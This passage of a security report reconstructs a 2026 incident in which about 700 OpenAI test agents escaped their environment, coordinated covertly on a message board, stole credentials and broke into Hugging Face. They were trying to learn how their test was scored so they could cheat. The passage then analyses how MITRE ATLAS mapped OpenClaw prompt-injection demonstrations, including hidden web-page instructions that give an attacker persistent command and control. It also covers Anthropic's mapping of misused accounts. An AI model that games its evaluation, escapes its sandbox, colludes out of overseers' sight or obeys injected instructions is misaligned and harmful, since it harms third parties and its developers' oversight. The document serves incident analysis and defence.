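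On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face realized that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

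OpenAI might have recognised the server name sooner if Hugging Face had known it by 17 July and passed it on when OpenAI called. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name, so sharing it then may not have been possible.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on 21 July, in a statement it described as preliminary. It attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported this alongside Hugging Face's statement from the previous week that the model was unknown.

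OpenAI also said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later technical report qualifies this, explaining that the 19 July alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its own systems without OpenAI's help.

### Corrections in late July

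Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes Hugging Face's totals of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives the daily counts of actions as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130.

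These figures include actions outside Hugging Face. The first two days account for 28% of the total and consist of the agents' escape from their test environment and their reconnaissance. Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That fits OpenAI's table of events, published a month later, which dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the end of the timeline. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The company's first disclosure mentioned both "tens of thousands" of actions and more than 17,000 recorded events, so the true number may be higher.

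The timeline also corrected the account of the entry route. On 16 July, Hugging Face had described two flaws that let the dataset run code. In a post matching the attack to its detection rules, the security firm Elastic explains that the first flaw disclosed files and only the second ran code. The disclosed files contained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, and according to OpenAI's table, the agents obtained them more than 11 hours before running any commands on those systems. A platform protected only against code execution would still have exposed the credentials.

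In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of the motive. The company believed that the agent had worked out that the platform might host the solutions to its test and was trying to cheat. Hugging Face presented this as an inference because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

On 28 July OpenAI added an update above its original statement, saying that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never intended to release and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It had found a few more cases in other tests, but nothing as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

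### The August accounts

OpenAI gave a last-minute talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026) used a video of the talk to compile the chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It starts on 7 May, two months before the intrusion, when OpenAI began training an experimental model. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another that month, and on 26 May some of them gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July, their activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the agents had used and deleted their messages, but by 8 July they had found another way to communicate.

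The statement of 21 July had made the intrusion look like the result of a single test with reduced safeguards. After the talk, it looked like the most serious case of behaviour that had begun in training and returned after OpenAI intervened.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731 MB private file from a user's account, so the intrusion reached at least some users' data. On 16 July, Hugging Face had left open whether this had happened.

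The report also lists warnings that OpenAI missed. An internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to an ExploitGym test and to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage, responders found that someone had taken over the internal server with administrator rights. They took the server offline and blocked the flaw, and tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant.

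The 5 July responders seem to have reconstructed the technical compromise correctly. But they did not connect it to behaviour that colleagues had already seen, so they treated the incident as a software flaw they could fix. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside inquiry did not examine this claim.

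### The outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, carried out the inquiry. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August to look at more data, which brought the total to six days.

The agreement set seven questions:

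- which models took part, and whether OpenAI meant them for production;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how their reasoning developed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how they collaborated;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out several matters that METR considers part of a full investigation, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise.

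The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The team saw only one from before OpenAI replaced the overloaded server on 6 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the events of May and June, and of the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

#### Transcripts and messages

On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team could use these to reconstruct the attack, but not to determine what share of the agents had joined it, because that search would mostly miss agents that had stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team also had the board's roughly 1.2 million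 entries, which it pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

To look for gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true figure could be a little lower. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and the team estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Some records were unreliable, and the team could not be sure it had found all of the unreliable ones.

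Wijk and colleagues could not run the research prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and often received it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This was less access than METR's own proposal calls for, but it was enough to answer most of the seven questions.

#### Using one of the attacking models as an analyst

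Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. The team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked selected passages by hand.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this method. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team expects that other errors remain.

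The team was also concerned about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but the analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

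The most uncomfortable possibility was that the model might deliberately mislead the investigators. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity they recognised as out of bounds, and the analysis agents were now reading records of that cooperation. The team noticed no lies, but doubted it would have detected them.

OpenAI could have had a second model from another developer repeat part of the analysis. It presumably would not have wanted to send unreleased transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model, such as the one Hugging Face used, on its own premises. If the two models had agreed, deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a less likely explanation of the findings, although both models could still have made the same errors.

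#### What OpenAI could remove

The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. It allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained the research prototype.

The investigators also disclose that they knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings that the investigators state plainly, but the tone may be gentler than it would otherwise have been.

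The two reports of 26 August confirm each other less strongly than two separate investigations would. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their work, and both reports rely on OpenAI's records. The best corroboration is where OpenAI's records match Hugging Face's, because the two companies collected their evidence separately.

Even the two reports of 26 August differ in places. OpenAI says that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working credentials at around 9:40. They are almost certainly describing the same event, but anyone working out how many users to warn would have to ask which count was right.

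### Which early statements held

Most of what Hugging Face said about its own systems in the first week proved correct, though some details changed. Statements about the agents changed more because OpenAI had the evidence about them.

| Question | First public answer | Answer by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models powered the agents? | Unknown | A research prototype for about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5% |
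| How many agents attacked? | A single "agent framework" using many short-lived environments | About 700 |
| How did they get in? | Through two flaws that ran code | Through one flaw that disclosed files and another that ran code |
| What did they take? | Access to limited internal datasets and several credentials | Also private code, a user's private file, and credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system |
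| Did they alter the software that Hugging Face distributes? | No | No evidence that they did |

The last answer is narrower than it may sound. OpenAI reports that agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to the code, which never reached a release. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against reading such findings too broadly, since a company can truthfully say that no unauthorised package went out even if an intruder could have changed its code.

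These accounts also use different names for the same research prototype, so someone reading quickly might think they describe three models. OpenAI calls it "Internal Model 1" in its blog post and an "internal-only research model" in its technical report, while Wijk and colleagues call it the "highly-persistent internal model".

#### The number of agents

Hugging Face's logs recorded actions from many temporary environments, which could have come from hundreds of agents or from one program that kept changing its environment. The company therefore had good reason to describe a single system in July. Wijk and colleagues established from the transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

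OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. These figures suggest that contact with other agents mattered a great deal, but they do not prove it. Agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat on their tests, so those that found it may already have been more inclined to join.

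#### The motive

OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and reasoning. The agents on the board already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scoring program would reject an answer unless they had found it by the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

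OpenAI's blog post of 26 August still describes the search for solutions online as a main cause, although it also discusses the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring. The two explanations overlap, but if people who run such tests hid the answers more carefully, they would address the cause OpenAI originally gave and do little about the motive that the outside team found.

The design of the test probably also contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and some may have had no solution. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed by legitimate means kept searching for other ways, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing time to continue for days.

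#### How the attack ended

Hugging Face's response only partly explains why the activity ended, although OpenAI said on 21 July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

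Hugging Face's response still made a difference, because some of those agents were downloading its source code in the first hour of 13 July. But the attack might have gone much further if the other agents had kept running. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but do not know what it was.

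## How incident reports become technique entries

Once investigators have reconstructed an incident, analysts match each step to a technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS. The shared names let defenders compare incidents across products. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a short report that matched the steps in four recent findings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to techniques and suggested mitigations for most of them.

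OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, at first under the names ClawdBot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can manage a calendar, browse the web and run system commands, and users can add "skills", which are third-party packages for new tasks. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) of the security firm HiddenLayer explain in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that the agent never asked for approval before running a tool. It also ran by default outside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In early February, more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways were reachable from the internet.

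| Date in 2026 | ATLAS case study | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the internet, and an outsider could read stored credentials and take over the agent |
| 26 January | AML.CS0049 | A skill with hidden instructions could run code on the computers of people who installed it |
| 1 February | AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer (CVE-2026-25253) |
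| 3 February | AML.CS0051 | A web page could make the agent take orders from an attacker's server from then on |

The report came out 15 days after the first case and six days after the last. MITRE could work this fast partly because researchers, not attackers, carried out all four. They had already described what they did, so MITRE did not have to identify anyone or recover events from logs. In the Hugging Face case, that work took about six weeks and needed records from two companies. The 15 days show how quickly MITRE can map an attack that someone else has already explained.

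The first case came closest to a real incident because the exposed interfaces presumably belonged to real users. But PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, labels it an exercise and names the researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly.

### From HiddenLayer's report to a case study

In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a user asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and runs a script, which adds more instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every conversation. From then on, the agent regularly checks the researchers' server for new tasks and carries them out. Security analysts call this way of controlling a compromised machine "command and control".

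PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* shows how ATLAS divides this demonstration into 18 steps and 17 techniques. In April 2026, Oeltjenbruns converted the case study to Attack Flow, a file format that records the steps of an attack in order, with each technique's number. The table gives six of the steps.

| What the researchers did | Tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
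| Acquired a web domain | Resource development | Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008) |
| Identified the markers that OpenClaw uses to structure its prompts | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) |
| Wrote the hidden instructions | Resource development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) |
| Got OpenClaw to follow them when it read the page | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
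| Changed the agent's behaviour in all new conversations | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread |
| Sent the agent tasks from a server | Command and control | AI Agent (AML.T0108) |

Eight of the 18 steps fall under reconnaissance, resource development and discovery. HiddenLayer could do all eight on its own machines, so a victim's logs would contain no trace of them.

Some of the matches are debatable. The case study classes the planted instructions taking effect in a new conversation as direct prompt injection. Another analyst could reasonably have called it indirect, since the instructions came from a file that a script had altered. They might also have chosen the Memory form of context poisoning over the Thread form, because the change carried over between conversations.

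The case study also departs from its source. In one of its 18 steps, the victim mistakes the researchers' web address for an official OpenClaw one. McCauley and colleagues mention no such mistake, and their "victim" is a hypothetical user who asks for a summary. They also showed that the agent could be made to send out all of the user's stored keys and tokens, but none of the steps is classified under credential access or exfiltration. Anyone who counts techniques across ATLAS case studies will miss that part of the demonstration.

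The Attack Flow format has a field for the analyst's confidence in each step, which could be used to record doubts like these. Oeltjenbruns left the field empty for the opening steps.

### How many of the techniques were new?

MITRE wrote that it had discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but did not say which seven. Its table lists 14 techniques, counting the two forms of supply chain compromise separately. MITRE had already added several of the 14 to ATLAS in the September 2025 release, according to its *Updates* (2025).

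| Techniques in the OpenClaw table | When they entered ATLAS |
|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Before September 2025, when MITRE added a "Triggered" form to it |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; Data from AI Services; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | September 2025 |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | First update of 2026, apparently in January |
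| Escape to Host | Apparently February 2026 |
| Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application; Drive-by Compromise; AI Supply Chain Compromise (AI Software and Model); User Execution: Malicious Link | Not established |

Eight of the 14 techniques in the table seem to have been in ATLAS before the OpenClaw report, which would leave at most six new ones. To reach seven, MITRE may have counted the January additions, or techniques that appear in the case studies but not in the table.

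Two techniques are good candidates of the second kind. The first is Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, which fits the malicious skill. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* says that the February release added it, along with Escape to Host. The second is AI Agent, the command-and-control technique in the HiddenLayer case. Its number, T0108, is higher than those of the January additions (T0096 and T0098 to T0101) described by Zenity, a security firm that contributes to ATLAS, which suggests that it was added later. Counting Escape to Host, three techniques were probably new, and four remain unidentified.

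The 2026 dates are less certain than the 2025 dates because they come from companies and an anonymous wiki, *MITRE ATLAS*. The wiki includes a warning that its version numbers come mainly from Vectra AI, which places the September 2025 additions in October and counts 14 of them, while MITRE lists 15. The wiki also gives the wrong case study number for the exposed control interfaces.

MITRE's claim that the techniques are "unique to OpenClaw" is harder to defend than its claim that they are "new". ATT&CK has had techniques called Escape to Host and Drive-by Compromise for years, and neither depends on a particular product. MITRE also contradicts itself in the next sentence, where it says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized "elsewhere". It probably meant that they were new to ATLAS and that its analysts had found them while studying OpenClaw. The wording could lead a company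 that runs a different agent to conclude that the report does not concern it.

### What the maturity labels show

In September 2025, MITRE began labelling each ATLAS technique with the evidence behind it. MITRE defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a demonstration, or in a red team exercise (an authorised mock attack), on a realistic AI system.
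- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

One success is enough for a technique to get the middle label, Demonstrated. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent* gives the technique this label with HiddenLayer's work as the only example. The label does not indicate how often the attack succeeds or whether it would work on a better-configured agent.

The OpenClaw table labels every entry Demonstrated or Realized. Researchers carried out all four cases, so none of them can support a Realized label, and the evidence for those labels has to come from elsewhere.

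A real attack on OpenClaw's users fits the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software. McCauley and colleagues reported that in the days before 3 February, someone had published several malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry where OpenClaw users share skills. These told the agent to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Apple computers. The report does not say how many people were affected, and MITRE did not include the attack among the four cases.

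The table appears to give the same label to supply chain compromise through a model. According to the entry, OpenClaw uses an outside language model without checking how the model's developer trained it. Nobody exploited this weakness in the four cases.

The third technique labelled Realized is exfiltration through an agent's tools. HiddenLayer did this to its own installation, which would justify the label Demonstrated. Atomic Stealer does not fit well either, because it is conventional malware that can steal data without the agent's help. MITRE may have had an incident with another product in mind, since the labels apply to a technique across the whole catalogue. The report does not identify one, so readers cannot check the label or tell whether something similar could happen with OpenClaw.

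Maturity labels can also be too low. The table appears to class prompt injection as Demonstrated, but the real prompt injections that CrowdStrike reported for 2025 seem to meet the definition of Realized. This matters more now that people can filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity, a feature that Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. A team that filtered for Realized techniques would not see prompt injection until MITRE updated the label.

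MITRE summarised the labels by saying that all the techniques had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". Security specialists normally use "in the wild" for real attacks, so the phrase makes the demonstrations sound like real attacks too. Adversa AI, a security vendor, quoted MITRE's summary and added that "these attacks are happening now". Part of its evidence was a poisoned skill with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but researchers had made that skill as a proof of concept. MITRE's description also suggests that they exploited a flaw in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, so many of the downloads may not have been real.

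#### Frequent techniques and chokepoints

MITRE also graphed the four attacks to find the techniques they shared, which included prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these techniques chokepoints that adversaries rely on.

Four cases cannot establish which techniques are most likely. If a technique appeared in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all such attacks would run from about 19% to 99%. Even that range assumes a random sample, but the four cases reflect what researchers found interesting to try.

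However, whether something is a chokepoint does not depend on frequency. If an attacker can only do harm by making the agent use a tool, restricting the agent's tools will help whichever route the attacker takes. MITRE could argue this from OpenClaw's design with very few cases.

### New technique, sub-technique or example

MITRE's release notes list additions without giving reasons for them, but the additions suggest how it decides.

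A new technique makes sense when the catalogue doesn't include the method. Zenity describes a backdoor called SesameOp, which received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. MITRE made SesameOp a case study, and it also inspired a new technique, AI Service API. The HiddenLayer attack uses the same tactic, command and control, but the agent itself fetches and carries out the orders. ATLAS has a separate technique for this, AI Agent.

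Defenders would have to look for the SesameOp and OpenClaw attacks in different ways. They might detect SesameOp by noticing that a program is contacting an AI service when it has no reason to. OpenClaw contacts one all the time, so only its actions would reveal that someone else was giving it orders. Separate entries are useful when detection or prevention differs this much.

A sub-technique covers a variant of a known method. Triggered prompt injection, for instance, takes effect only when a specific event occurs. HiddenLayer planted instructions that ran each time the user greeted the agent. Much of the advice on prompt injection still applies, but a test that checks only the agent's immediate response would miss this variant.

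Most incidents don't need a new entry. In the invented travel agency case, only the pretext and the wording were new, so MITRE would add the incident to ATLAS as another example of indirect prompt injection. MITRE can also widen an existing entry, as it did in September 2025 when it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Adding techniques quickly gives defenders a name for a method before many attackers use it, but too many entries make the catalogue harder to apply. In January 2026, MITRE added AI Agent Clickbait to ATLAS, a technique in which web content lures an AI browser into unwanted actions. Zenity's examples include hiding instructions in a web page, which is also indirect prompt injection. Two analysts could therefore file the same attack under different techniques, and the count for each technique would be too low. An early entry labelled Feasible or Demonstrated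 still seems better than none, if MITRE is willing to merge it with another later.

#### Who proposes and reviews entries

Outsiders propose many entries. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 companies with contributing to Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies. It also created new procedures for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter do not explain who reviews the submissions or what evidence a new technique requires.

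The review matters because some contributors have a commercial interest. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, says its researchers contributed substantially to the first ATLAS update of 2026. It also says companies need "agent-aware" security. Zenity may be right, and it probably sees attacks in its work with customers that MITRE would otherwise miss. But a vendor is more likely to propose techniques that its product can detect. Publishing the reasons for accepting or rejecting submissions would help readers judge whether this affects the catalogue.

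### Monthly and half-yearly releases

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. Its list of updates has entries in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. A technique that was ready at a random moment in that period would have waited about two months on average for the next update. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE had switched to monthly releases by May 2026, which cuts the average wait to about two weeks. This wait is in addition to the time MITRE needs to review a submission.

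Cunningham and Dotter also say that Secure AI helped to produce the "first ATLAS Rapid Response Report", as a faster model for analysing new incidents. They do not name the report, but it is almost certainly the OpenClaw report, because MITRE had described that report as the first in a broader series and Sundar thanked the leader of the Secure AI project when he announced it. MITRE does not appear to have published a second report, even on the Hugging Face intrusion.

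ATT&CK has a slower cycle, with releases in April and October. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as a new Campaign. ATT&CK uses that term for a set of related intrusions over a limited period. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targets Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, a single attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into the nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and took hundreds of millions of records on citizens.

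The security firm Gambit Security reported the breach in February 2026, according to the wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*. ATT&CK added it in October, about eight months later, compared with 15 days for the first OpenClaw case. The half-yearly schedule explains only part of the delay, because the April release came about two months after Gambit's report and did not include the breach. MITRE adds few campaigns of any kind, and the total rose only from 59 in the April release to 61 in version 20.

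The two delays are not directly comparable. The Mexican breach was a real intrusion into nine agencies, and Gambit could describe the attacker only as "a single unknown adversary". MITRE had to rely on evidence from victims and investigators, whereas HiddenLayer had written down its own attack. Many security products also build on ATT&CK, so an error in it would spread widely. Eight months is acceptable for a reference work, but in the meantime defenders had to get their advice from Gambit and other companies.

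### Measuring the accuracy of a mapping

Fast mapping is only useful if the matches are right. Researchers test an analyst or a language model by comparing the techniques they list with a reference list, usually one that several experts have agreed on. Precision is the share of the listed techniques that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the techniques on the reference list that the analyst or model found.

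Suppose experts agree on four techniques for the travel agency incident: LLM Prompt Injection, Credentials in Files, Valid Accounts and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The last technique covers the reply that contained the password, because Zenity's definition includes making an agent send data out by email. A language model and a human analyst each read the agency's report.

| | Language model | Human analyst |
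|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials in Files | Yes | No |
| Valid Accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | No | Yes |
| Phishing (wrong) | Yes | No |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (wrong) | Yes | No |
| Precision | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Recall | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The model and the analyst had the same recall but missed different techniques. They agree on two of the six techniques that either of them listed, or 33%. If the agency published the model's list, other firms would waste time on phishing and context poisoning, and might not think to check what their assistants send out. With the analyst's list, they might not look for passwords in shared files. For urgent advice, low recall is probably a more serious problem than low precision, because a reader can discard an irrelevant technique more easily than notice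 a missing one.

The result also depends on how strictly the researchers score. If the reference list specifies indirect prompt injection and the model outputs only "LLM Prompt Injection", only a lenient scorer would mark it correct. Precision and recall from two studies are comparable only if both used the same level of detail in scoring.

Percent agreement can be misleading for rare techniques. Two analysts might read the same 100 reports and each find lateral movement (an intruder's spread from one machine to others) in six of them. If they pick entirely different reports, they don't agree on a single case of lateral movement, but their agreement is still 88% because neither found it in the other 88 reports. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In this example, kappa is slightly below zero, so the analysts did no better than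 chance.

High agreement does not prove accuracy, because two analysts who use the same language model to draft their lists may well make the same mistakes. MITRE's OpenClaw report gives no figure for precision, recall or agreement. It covers only four cases, so a second analyst could have quickly mapped them all independently, and readers would have known to treat any matches the analysts disagreed on with caution.

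### Anthropic's mapping of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* raises the same questions on a larger scale. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic studied 832 Claude accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. They summarized what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

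The accounts average 16.7 observations each, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. Each technique an account used therefore seems to count as one observation, no matter how often the account used it.

Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

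Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They add these components, whereas risk formulas often multiply them. Someone who builds a working attack tool by accident might score 0 for intent, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact. Adding these gives 55, but multiplying them would give zero and hide the case. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

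The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that accounts involved in lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may result from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

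#### How far to trust the counts

Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map to techniques. This probably favours long technical sessions, and may be one reason 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic can see what a user asked for and what Claude did, but it often cannot tell whether the attack worked on the victim's network. The percentages describe how these users used Claude, not how often each technique occurs in real attacks.

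The study gives no precision, recall or agreement figures for its mapping. Working from summaries could have lowered recall, because the extraction step cannot recover a technique that the summary leaves out. If the summaries kept 90% of the techniques and the extraction found 90% of those, the final list would contain 81% of the original techniques.

False matches would distort the figures for rare techniques most. If the mapping wrongly attributed lateral movement to 2% of the accounts that had not used it, about 16 of the 54 matches would be errors, or 30%. The same error rate for malware development would produce only five or six false matches among 560. The finding that most accounts sought help with malware would therefore hold even if the mapping were fairly inaccurate, but findings about lateral movement need a much more accurate one. Checking the 54 accounts by hand would have been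 enough to identify the false matches.

#### What ATT&CK does not capture

All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues conclude that the catalogue doesn't capture what makes the most dangerous attackers different. Their main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the operator of an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let the agent choose and carry out many of the steps.

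A list of techniques would also miss how the Hugging Face intrusion was coordinated. Analysts can match the credential theft and the commands run on Hugging Face's servers to ATT&CK entries, but the list would look much the same whether one person had done it all or about 700 agents had coordinated the attack through a message board.

Guru and colleagues propose new categories, spanning the existing tactics, for autonomous decisions and the chaining of techniques. These would give analysts a standard way to record that an agent ran the attack. But autonomy describes how a whole attack unfolds, while an ATT&CK technique describes a step that defenders can look for. A victim may also be unable to tell from its logs who or what chose the next step. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell how many agents it was facing. Analysts could instead record autonomy in a format such as Attack Flow,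 which already preserves the order of the steps. The list of techniques could then stay as it is.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. Version 20 followed in October, with new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for attacks on company networks.

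## How techniques become mitigations and detections

A technique name helps defenders recognise an attack, but they also need to know what to do about it. Analysts can give them four kinds of guidance, each requiring different evidence and a different amount of time. The table applies all four to the invented travel agency, whose assistant emailed a supplier's password to an outsider. The times are rough estimates.

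| Output | Travel agency example | Evidence needed | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Change the supplier's password and stop the assistant sending mail | Which accounts and systems the attacker reached | Minutes to hours |
| Catalogue mitigation | Restrict the assistant's tools after it reads outside content | Which technique the attacker used and why it worked | Days to weeks |
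| Detection rule | Raise an alert when outgoing mail contains a stored password | Logs that record the behaviour, and normal activity to compare it with | Hours for a draft, longer to tune it |
| Updated filter | Block enquiries worded like the malicious one | The text of the attack, and legitimate messages to test against | Hours for a text pattern, weeks for a retrained model |

Immediate action requires the least evidence. Hugging Face closed the entry route and replaced credentials before it knew whose agents had attacked it. But replacing stolen credentials helps only the organisation that lost them, whereas the other three outputs can also protect organisations the attacker has not reached yet. A filter that matches an attacker's wording is quick to make but easy to evade. A catalogue mitigation stays useful for longer, but it is general, so someone has to turn it into settings for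 a particular product.

### Counting the mitigations for OpenClaw

In its February 2026 OpenClaw report, MITRE links 11 of the 14 techniques to at least one ATLAS mitigation, using ten different mitigations in total.

| ATLAS mitigation | What it involves | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
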